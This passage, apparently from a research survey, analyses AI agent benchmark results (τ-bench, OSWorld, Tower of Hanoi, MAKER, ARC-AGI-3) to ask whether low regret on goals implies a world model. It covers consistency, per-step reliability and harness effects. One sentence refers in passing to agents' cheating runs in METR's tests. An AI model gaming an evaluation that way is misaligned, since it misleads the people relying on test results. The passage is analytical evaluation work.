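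The project's online results show that an agent's consistency is a poor guide to its regret. In the GAIA ranking in Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, the most and least accurate agents have accuracies of 79.2% and 12.9% but the same outcome consistency, 0.84. Princeton HAL's *Provider* lists the most accurate agent as Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the questions correctly on average, but its outcome consistency was only 0.60, which means it had mixed results on at least two fifths of the questions.

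The published τ-bench scores let us calculate how many tasks each model always completed and how many it never completed. The table uses scores from Princeton HAL's pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These scores are consistent with three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

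| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with three successes | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks with three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |

The number of tasks with mixed results barely changes between models. The main difference is that the newer models always succeed at many tasks that Claude 3 Haiku always fails. This greatly reduces regret but has little effect on outcome consistency.

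With so few runs, the consistency scores are also too high on average. An agent that succeeds half the time at every task has a true consistency of 0, but three runs per task would give it an average score of 0.33, because all three runs will sometimes have the same outcome by chance.

For the same reason, three runs are not enough to determine whether GPT-5.5 has a regret above 1/2 on any of these tasks. Consider an agent that always succeeds at 16 of the tasks and succeeds half the time at the other ten. Its expected accuracy would be 81%, close to GPT-5.5's, and in about a third of three-run tests it would fail at least two tasks on every run. GPT-5.5's results are therefore compatible with a worst-case regret of 1/2 on this small set. GPT-5's results on OSWorld are incompatible with that regret if a few of its unsolved tasks are solvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash had slightly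 higher accuracies on τ-bench than GPT-5.5, at 82.1% and 80.8%. All these models are older than the strongest agents of late 2026, which may do better.

### Changed wording and changed environments

Users phrase the same request in different ways. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' illustrations, an agent correctly books a flight "departing Friday morning" but searches for the wrong date when the customer writes "Friday AM". Under the theorems, both requests express the same goal, since the same bookings would satisfy them. An agent's success on a goal therefore depends on how often users choose each wording, and a test with only one wording may miss a serious weakness.

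The researchers had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction, then divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals, capping the ratio at 1. They also changed the environment without changing its meaning, for example by renaming a database field from "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or giving times as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Ratio with new wording | Ratio with changed environment |
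|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Rewording the requests didn't reduce GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench but reduced it by about 9% on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think the tasks explain the difference. On τ-bench, a slightly different reading of a request still leads to one of a few possible operations, whereas on GAIA it can lead to an entirely different web search.

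Regret on individual tasks can change even when the ratio is 1. If a rewording makes an agent fail at three tasks it used to complete but succeed at three others it used to fail, its average accuracy is unchanged, but its worst-case regret may have risen. The changes to the environment also affected only how information was named, formatted and arranged, while Richens and Everitt's theorem requires a far wider range of interventions.

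Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar sensitivity in the OSWorld experiment. It solved 61.2% of the tasks in all three runs when the environment was unchanged, and 55.7% when two of the three runs had cosmetic changes. If an agent's success depends on such details, a long series of successes in identical copies of an environment overstates how well the agent would do in ordinary use.

### Ambiguous instructions and faulty tasks

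An agent's developers could reply that flaws in the benchmark cause many of these failures. One OSWorld task asks the agent to use Google Scholar to add an entry for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to an existing table. The scoring program compares the result with an exact answer, so an agent fails if it makes a different but reasonable choice about which version of a citation figure to enter or which link to use for LeCun's most cited paper.

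As with the cheating runs in METR's tests, the effect of a recorded failure on regret depends on the goal. The failure counts fully toward regret if the goal is to pass the scoring program. If the goal is to do what the instruction asks, the agent may have succeeded anyway, so the recorded failure doesn't measure its regret.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instructions to include whatever the scoring program checks, and corrected the rewrites by hand where necessary. This reduced the inconsistency but left most of it in place. The share of tasks that the model did not solve in all three runs fell from 54.6% to 42.4% for GPT-5, from 38.8% to 32.7% for Claude, and only from 64.3% to 61.8% for Kimi.

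GPT-5 failed in all three runs on at least 11% of the tasks with clarified instructions, and Claude on at least 15%. These minimums follow from the published averages, which limit how many tasks can have mixed results, since each such task contributes at least one success in three runs. The researchers also let the agents retry up to five times after feedback from a simulated user who knew what the scoring program expected. Even then, GPT-5 failed in all three runs on at least 7% of the tasks, and Claude on at least 9%. Ambiguity probably does not explain most of these failures, but some of the scoring programs may reject correct work.

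Such errors can be common. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found in 2025 that the other 24 contained wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or unclear requests. In Princeton HAL's results for Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy is 52.8% on the full set and 71.8% on the 26 tasks. Removing the faulty tasks therefore lowers its failure rate by about 40%, from 47.2% to 28.2%, without any change in the agent.

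However, leaving out the faulty tasks did not reliably raise consistency. A wrong answer key tends to produce the same failure every time, which counts as consistent. Wrong keys are therefore a better explanation for tasks that an agent never solves than for tasks with mixed results. GPT-5.5 still had mixed results on five of the 26 sound tasks.

If OSWorld had as many faulty tasks as τ-bench, they could in principle account for all of the roughly 80 tasks (22%) that GPT-5 never solved. But if even a few of those 80 are sound and possible to solve, GPT-5's worst-case regret is above 1/2.

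## Long sequences of simple steps

Tasks with a known number of checkable steps come closest to measuring success at a given goal depth. Researchers built them to study how reliably models follow instructions. METR's task lengths, measured in hours, and the repeated runs on OSWorld don't include a count of sub-goals.

### Adding up a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes carrying out a good plan. To separate the two causes, they gave the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names one or more words, and the model must look up their numbers, add them to a running total and report the result. With one word per turn, each turn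 is a sub-goal, so 100 turns make a goal of depth 100.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps at which its success falls to s is therefore

H = ln s / ln p

With a step accuracy of 99.9%, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, an 80% chance of completing 223 and a 99% chance of completing 10. Raising the step accuracy to 99.99% makes each of these lengths about ten times greater. Ord's model of METR's data has the same form, but uses a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human instead of for each step.

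Sinha and colleagues first tested models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. A model with constant step accuracy would fall that far in 15 turns if its accuracy were about 95.5%.

In a second test, reasoning models received all the words in a single turn and reported only the final total. The table shows the most words each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. The other columns are calculated from the formula.

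| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied step accuracy | Implied steps at 50% | Implied steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% | 6,759 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% | 1,342 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% | 1,193 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% | 373 | 5 |

In the 2025 theorem's terms, the goal has a depth of 1 however long the sequence is, because the model can add the numbers in any order and the researchers check only one total. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a network could in principle do the additions in parallel. They repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters, and reasoning again greatly increased the length models could handle.

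### Accuracy falls as a run goes on

The formula assumes a constant step accuracy, but accuracy declined over the run in the turn-by-turn test. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

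*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. In less artificial work, accuracy starts much lower and still declines. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examined agents making business decisions and found that mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after an error. Even if step accuracy stayed at 0.58, an agent would complete two steps in a row only about a third of the time.

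Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and adding long numbers. In their model, small inaccuracies in how a network attends to its input build up over the length c of the task, and the answer goes wrong once their sum crosses a threshold. The resulting curve has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the answer can go wrong. For q = 2 it simplifies to

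success = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

This curve stays close to 1 for short tasks and then drops quickly. If it passes through 50% at 693 steps, it gives 80% success at 455 steps and 99% at 269, whereas a constant step accuracy gives 80% at 223 steps and 99% at 10. The task length measured at 50% success is therefore a poor guide to the length at 99%.

The 2025 theorem's error bound is less sensitive to the shape of the curve. At p = 0.5, the lowest bound is about 0.04 both for this curve and for a constant 99.9% success rate per sub-goal, but this curve reaches it at a depth of about 515 instead of 1,000.

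### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked reasoning models to list all the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 disks (31 moves), but models began to fail at around 8 disks (255 moves), and accuracy then fell to nearly zero. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no difference. The researchers concluded that the models had a limited ability to follow logical steps.

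The position of the first mistake also fits poorly with a constant error rate. Claude made its first mistake after about 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. If every move were equally likely to be wrong, the number of disks would not affect how far the model gets before its first mistake.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments had tested whether the models would write out long lists. Some outputs stopped partway with a note about keeping the answer from getting too long. A hard limit on output cannot explain the early failures, because Lawsen estimated that 64,000 tokens are enough for at least 12 disks. Lawsen also pointed out that some versions of River Crossing, another puzzle in the study, have no solution. Failures on them do not count toward regret.

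Under the theorems, though, choosing to stop early is as much a failure as making a wrong move. It would also make the agent do worse on probe goals, because an agent that stops before the last payment attempt can lose a bet it chose correctly.

Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, or 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were correct. The models could clearly produce the method, so the failures came from carrying it out move by move. Raju and Netrapalli came to a similar conclusion from another version of the puzzle. They supplied a simple rule for each move and shuffled the disks' labels so that models could not reproduce a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed, but it followed their curve, which they took as evidence that small errors had accumulated, not that reasoning had failed.

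### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER uses GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and calls it separately for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model must return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, since these often come from confused reasoning. It collects further answers until one is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next call.

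If the correct answer competes with a single wrong one, a lead of k votes selects the correct answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the system completes s steps with this probability raised to the power s. For an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues observed for short answers, the chance of completing all the moves is:

| Votes ahead | Chance of completing 1,048,575 moves |
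|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. The run departed somewhat from this assumption, and one step took 18 rounds of voting, but the system made no mistake. A single completed run by itself would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above 5%. The voting record is much stronger evidence because it contains several answers for each of a million steps.

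### Steps on which voting fails

Voting helps only if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the correct answer only 23% of the time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which N red and N blue pieces change places along a line in (N + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the models had the strategy and made each move in a separate call. Most moves were easy, but on a few the models usually gave the wrong answer.

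Their method, LEAD, first asks for several independent answers. If these disagree, it has the model predict eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before it. It keeps only predictions that agree with the moves already made and holds a vote on the disputed move. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to notice it. The results for GPT-5.2, set to use little reasoning, were:

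| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One call per move, with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With simple voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle almost every time but never solved the 255-move one. No value of p makes the formula H = ln s / ln p fit both results. A worst-case theorem that covers goals up to depth 288 also covers the 255-move puzzle, on which the agent's regret is at or near 1. The difficult moves also differed between models, so a test that finds none for one model is weak evidence that another has none.

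### Longer procedures in 2026

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had an agent compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length fingerprint. The agent must call simple tools 196 times in a prescribed order and copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on one hosting service, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint got it right. Another 71 runs, including some that the researchers aborted during development, produced none. The success rate therefore lies between 20% and 62%, depending on how many of those 71 count as failures. The agent usually failed early if the software deleted its reasoning after each turn.

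*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes a task in which a model processes 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model must add two numbers, copy a code, increase a counter by one and notice whether the code has appeared before. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, made no errors in 6 of 20 runs and made its first error within 25 records in 5 others.

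Each run used a different set of records, and the model always picked the most probable token. When Serval repeated runs of the smaller Qwen3-8B on the same records, the number of errors hardly changed. Qwen3-32B would therefore probably fail every time on the 14 sets of records where it failed once. If so, its regret is 1 on those 14 goals and 0 on the other six, which averages 0.7 but exceeds any worst-case limit below 1.

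*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on written-out arithmetic procedures. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. If the error rate per step were constant, accuracy of 63% at 5 steps would fall close to zero at 95. The averages combine different models and calculations of very different difficulty, so they do not give the per-step accuracy of any one agent.

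Newer models still do worse on longer tasks when the steps are harder. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate chains of events in three dimensions. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the latter running in Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code, each scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as on short chains. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI. These scores measure the quality of difficult work, so they don't measure step accuracy on simple steps.

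### How close this comes to the theorem's condition

According to the 2025 theorem, a deterministic agent with 50% of the best possible success at depth 101 has an error of at most 0.1 at p = 0.5. If the agent is equally reliable at every sub-goal, it must succeed at each one 99.3% of the time (0.5^(1/101)). Other combinations of depth and regret that guarantee the same error are no easier to meet. Depth 64 at 80% success requires 99.7% per sub-goal, and depth 501 at 10% success requires 99.5%.

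The next table converts the measured success rates into an average reliability per step:

| Agent and task | Steps | Success | Reliability per step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, running total by turns | under 15 | 50% | about 95% | Sinha and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b, MD5 | 196 | 20% to 62% | 99.2% to 99.8% | Pai and Xian |
| Qwen3-32B, records | 400 | 30% | 99.7% | Serval |
| GPT-5.2 with voting, 16 pieces | 288 | 96% | 99.99% | Pushkin and Abbé |
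| GPT-5.2 with voting, 15 pieces | 255 | 0% | none | Pushkin and Abbé |

So some agents reach the necessary reliability at the necessary depth, at least on average over one kind of task. Qwen3-32B is well below that reliability on one task and above it on another, though both consist of simple steps. Its reliability per step depends on the kind of step, so high reliability on one task doesn't show that it is reliable on others.

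Even the agents that exceed 99.3% have met only part of the condition. In all these tasks, the researchers prescribed the sequence, and every correct action had only one possible result. Probe goals require an agent to choose between two uncertain branches, and these tasks never did. An agent could therefore complete a million such steps without estimating how often a payment fails.

For deterministic transitions, the theorem requires correct choices on short probe goals about every transition, and long prescribed routes cover few of those transitions. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks has 3²⁰ positions, about 3.5 billion. The shortest solution passes through 0.03% of them and makes one of the two or three legal moves in each. The same rules apply in every position, so a model that follows them on this route may well follow them elsewhere, but Meyerson and colleagues did not test that.

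The prompts also contained most of the knowledge that a world model would have to supply. Sinha and colleagues provided the dictionary, and the puzzle prompts stated the rules and the strategy. A success shows that the model can apply a rule it has just read, but an agent in an unfamiliar web shop has to infer the rules from what happens.

A more relevant experiment would keep the long sequence but make some steps fail at a fixed rate that the agent can learn only by trying them. It would then offer the agent bets on how often those steps will succeed.

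### Whose success it is

In the theorems, the agent is the entire policy, so the agent that solved the million-move task is MAKER as a whole. GPT-4.1 mini gave the answers, while ordinary code tracked the position, rejected suspicious answers and counted the votes. On its own, GPT-4.1 mini would almost certainly have failed within a few thousand moves.

But Meyerson and colleagues also measured the model's own ability to predict the next state, since each call had to return the position that follows the move. GPT-4.1 mini got both the move and the resulting position right about 999 times in 1,000, so we don't need a theorem to infer from its success that it can predict transitions on this route. The model had the rules in its prompt, so the figure doesn't show how well it would predict transitions in environments whose rules it has to discover.

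Voting could also help a system meet the theorems' conditions on probe goals. Suppose a model presses the right button in 60% of runs. Voting until one button leads by ten votes raises this to 98%, which may bring the system's regret below the limit even if the model's own regret is above it. Voting strengthens a preference the model already had, the same one that Cifuentes's observer infers from repeated runs. If the model favours the wrong button, voting therefore makes the system choose that button more often.

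Other parts of a harness supply information that the model would otherwise have to track. In Serval's experiments, Qwen3-8B made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When software inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs. In a later test with the same irrelevant text and 200 records per run, the model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when the software also stated the correct count before each record. The reminder made the system's count reliable, but this does not show that the model could keep count by itself.

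Tools can take over execution entirely. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) notes that an agent with a calculator may multiply numbers of any size without error, and mostly tests models without tools to measure the model itself. The theorems can be applied just as well to the agent with the calculator, but its low regret may reflect knowledge held in the calculator. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, finds that reliable execution increasingly depends on the harness and that the harness's contribution is hard to separate from the model's. To learn which part contains the world model, researchers would have to vary the model and the harness separately.

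## Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

An agent playing the games in ARC-AGI-3 receives no rules or strategy, so it has to learn by playing what its actions do and what counts as winning. The agents that worked through long sequences of simple steps, by contrast, had the rules and a strategy in their prompts. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that develops tests of machine intelligence, released the benchmark in March 2026 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

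### The games and their score

Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. Nothing changes between its turns. Each game has at least six levels, which the agent must complete in order. Random play occasionally completes the first level, and later levels combine what a player has learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike any other.

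Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve all the games refers to this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored only 48%.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If the median person who completes a level needs h actions and the agent needs a, the agent's credit for that level is

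credit = min(1.15, h/a)²

An unfinished level earns nothing. The second level of a game has twice the weight of the first, the third has three times the weight, and so on. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed, and the benchmark score is the mean over all games. To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times as many actions on a level as the median person. For games with five levels, this gives:

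| Levels completed in every game | Actions compared with the median person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | The same | 100% |
| All 5 | Twice as many | 25% |
| All 5 | Five times as many | 4% |
| The first 4 | The same | 67% |

The theorems' goals have no time limit, so an agent that completes every level slowly has no regret on the goal of completing them, but it could score as low as 4%. A high score is more informative, because the score cannot exceed the average share of levels completed. Subtracting the score from 100% therefore gives an upper limit on the failure rate, and so on average regret.

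For the public games, this failure rate equals regret because the best possible success rate is 100%. The foundation wrote a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying recorded human solutions.

### From under 1% to 100%

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. A completed level earns at least 4% of its weight, so Opus 4.6 completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight. People who completed one of these games took a median of eight minutes, whereas METR had estimated the model's time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours. A long time horizon on software tasks therefore didn't imply low regret on short tasks of another kind.

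Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Since September, ARC Prize has published scores for two harnesses, a standard one that is the same for every model and a "provider adapter" that uses the model developer's memory features.

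| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives those for Gemini and GPT-6.2 Astra and the standard score for Fable 5.2. An earlier report, in November, had given that score as 79%. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness, but the gap between this score and the standard one suggests that the harness was the adapter.

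To score 100%, an agent has to complete every level of every game. GPT-6 Astra must also have done so, because it scored 99.95%, and leaving the last level of a six-level game unfinished would have lowered its score by half a percentage point. By contrast, GPT-5 failed about 22% of OSWorld tasks in all ten runs. Neither Astra model has a failed task on ARC-AGI-3 that would show its worst-case regret is high.

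The results do not show that the agent's regret is low, either. ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once. If 55 games without a failure are a fair sample of such games, we can be 95% confident that the agent's average failure rate on such games is below about 5%. But one success proves little about any single game. Showing with 95% confidence that regret is below 1/2 on all 55 games would take 11 flawless runs of each. At the $18,817 that ARC Prize reports for GPT-6 Astra's best run, this would cost about $207,000.

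The existing runs suggest that luck played little part. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with the adapter at six reasoning settings, and it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. At the lowest-scoring setting, it left at most 3.3% of the levels unfinished.

### What the adapted setup changes

When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July, it found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief comments but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost its early observations.

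OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the model's private reasoning from move to move and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons require shared settings, but its provider adapter now works much like OpenAI's harness. The standard harness still requires the model to write anything it will need later in visible notes.

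Reasoning longer didn't make up for the missing memory. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting, well below the 96.7% it scored with the adapter and no private reasoning. Oddly, with the standard harness it scored higher with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Perhaps the model wrote more of its reasoning in the visible notes when it couldn't reason privately.

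A policy's choices depend on the history, so a harness that deletes part of that history creates a different policy. The scores of 70.3% and 100% therefore belong to two different agents. The gap between them is also consistent with Nayebi's result that low regret requires a memory that can distinguish histories that call for different actions.

### How the games fit the theorems

The games have a finite number of states, as the 2025 theorem requires, and some levels are small enough to map completely. To check a level, the foundation's software starts from the opening position, tries every available action and records each new position in a graph. For the first level of one game, it calculated that random play wins with a probability of exactly 1 in 355.

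ARC Prize describes the games' mechanics as deterministic, so an agent that met the 2025 theorem's condition would have to be exactly right about every transition.

However, the agent doesn't always see the full state. The software in *ARC-AGI-3* identifies a position by the visible grid and hidden variables, so two positions can look the same but develop differently. The 2025 theorem as stated therefore doesn't apply, but this doesn't rule out Cifuentes's extension. An agent with a complete memory can also get around the problem. The starting position is fixed and the outcomes are certain, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the hidden variables from the list of actions so far, though the standard harness may drop part of that list.

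Whether every position can be reached from every other depends on what players may do. Some games have an undo action, and human testers could restart the current level at any time. A restart makes every position in a level reachable again, even if the player has lost a life. But players couldn't go back to a completed level, and no action gives the agent back the moves it has used from its allowance. To satisfy the assumption that every position is reachable from every other, an experimenter would have to remove the limit on moves and let the agent restart a level after winning it.

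The mismatch over goals is more serious. A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of what to achieve, whereas an agent in ARC-AGI-3 learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to work out which positions count as a win. An agent could know exactly what every key does and still fail because it misunderstood the aim. That failure would count fully toward its regret on the goal of winning, but it would not be evidence of errors in its transition estimates.

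Each level also has just one goal. "Eventually win this level" has a depth of 1, and completing the six levels of a game in order has a depth of 6. The theorems require success on goals about every transition, including those that no winning route uses. The foundation's replay program, for example, has no regret on any level of the public games, but it only replays a stored list of moves, which doesn't require a model of what would happen after any other move.

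GPT-6.2 Astra differs because it had no recorded solutions to the private games. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, since the foundation's standard was that random play should win a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. More systematic search helps somewhat, but the winning program in a 2025 trial competition, which learned to predict which actions would change the picture and concentrated on those, scored only 12.58%. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it worked out much of how the games function, although the inference rests on the lack of a better explanation, not on the theorems.

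### Competence at the start and after exploration

The theorems can't apply to an agent that has just opened an unfamiliar game. Suppose two games begin with the same picture, but the up key moves a block in one and does nothing in the other. The agent can meet a probe goal either by pressing left now and later seeing the up key move the block, or by pressing right now and later seeing the key do nothing. At the start, the agent has the same information in both games, so it must press left with the same probability q in each. Its regret is then at least 1 − q in the game where the key works and at least q in the other. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, which is too high for Cifuentes's theorem. An agent that always presses left has a regret of 1 in the game where the key does nothing, and fails the 2025 condition as well.

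Greater intelligence does not help here, because the agent has to commit itself before it can try the key. The ordinary goal of winning the level, by contrast, lets the agent explore first, and mistakes that it can reverse do not count as regret in the theorems. An agent can therefore have zero regret on every level even if it starts with no knowledge of the game.

After the agent has explored a game, we can treat the agent with that history in its memory as a new policy and test it on new goals from that point. If its regret on these goals is low enough, the theorems imply that it has a world model of the game. Part of that model may be in the agent's notes or retained reasoning, so deleting them could remove that part even though the language model itself is unchanged.

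Some of this acquired knowledge can be inspected. In one game, GPT-6 Astra's notes listed the lengths of several mechanisms and the coordinates of the controls that changed them. ARC Prize also tested the model in a harness where it could run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the patrols' movements, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, makes this the agent's main method. In their harness, the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests them against its observations and plans with them. The harness scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, counting the better of two attempts at games that first scored below 80.

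Such a program is itself a world model, whether or not the agent meets any theorem's condition, but its accuracy has to be tested. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind, welcomed Astra's notes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) but said the key unknown was how robust they are. ARC Prize published examples of the notes and programs but not the share of their predictions that came true.

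Agents can also start with knowledge of a game. The software company Agno reached 100% on public games in "warm runs", in which the agent used lessons saved from earlier attempts. In another run, Agno gave a Gemini model the lessons that GPT-5.6 had learned. People can also supply this knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness developed at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game. On another game, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness.

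The foundation tries to exclude such preparation because it wants to measure how efficiently an agent learns. The theorems apply regardless of where an agent's knowledge came from, so an agent that had studied a game's rules beforehand could meet their regret bounds from its first move. Preparation still matters for how far a result extends, because an agent with saved lessons for 25 games may have low regret in those games and no advantage in a 26th.

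### Goals for an agent that has finished exploring

An agent that wins a game efficiently may have seen very little of it. Suppose a level has 500 positions and five possible actions in each, which makes 2,500 combinations. If the median person needs 50 actions, GPT-6 Astra would need about 24 at its average saving of 51.7%, so it would observe the results of at most 1% of the combinations. It can still predict the other results correctly if it has found general rules, such as "a block slides until it hits something". But the score doesn't measure whether it is right about cases that no level requires, and trying them can only lower the score.

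Asking the agent to win the same level again would be a useful first test. The foundation estimates the fewest actions needed by a player who knows the rules. If an agent needs 30 actions the first time and matches the estimated minimum of 20 the second, the difference shows what it learned. But this tests only one route, and the replay program could match the agent's result.

An experimenter could instead show the agent pictures of other positions and ask it to reach them, several in a row for greater depth. The level's graph shows which positions are reachable, so the experimenter would know that success was possible. With arbitrary targets, the agent would have to use moves that winning never required.

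Probe goals about moves the agent has not tried would match the theorems most closely. The agent would restart the level with its memory intact and be told a position, an action and a possible result. It would press left to bet that the result will follow, or right to bet that it won't, and then go to the position and take the action. Because outcomes are deterministic, one attempt settles each bet, and the graph already contains the answer.

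The experimenter could name the true result in half the bets and a plausible wrong one in the other half, so that an agent that always bet against the named result would win only 50% of the time. If the experimenter instead drew the results at random from the 500 positions, that agent would win 99.8% of the time. With the balanced design, 299 wins in a row on randomly chosen bets would establish an average failure rate below 1%, as with repeated runs of a task.

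To meet a worst-case limit on regret, an agent would have to bet correctly about every combination in the level. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have learned the mechanics it needed to win, and could have low regret on goals that use them. But if it always acted on one wrong belief about an interaction it had never tried, its regret on the corresponding probe goal would be 1, even though it scored 100%.

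## Small environments where the best possible success is known

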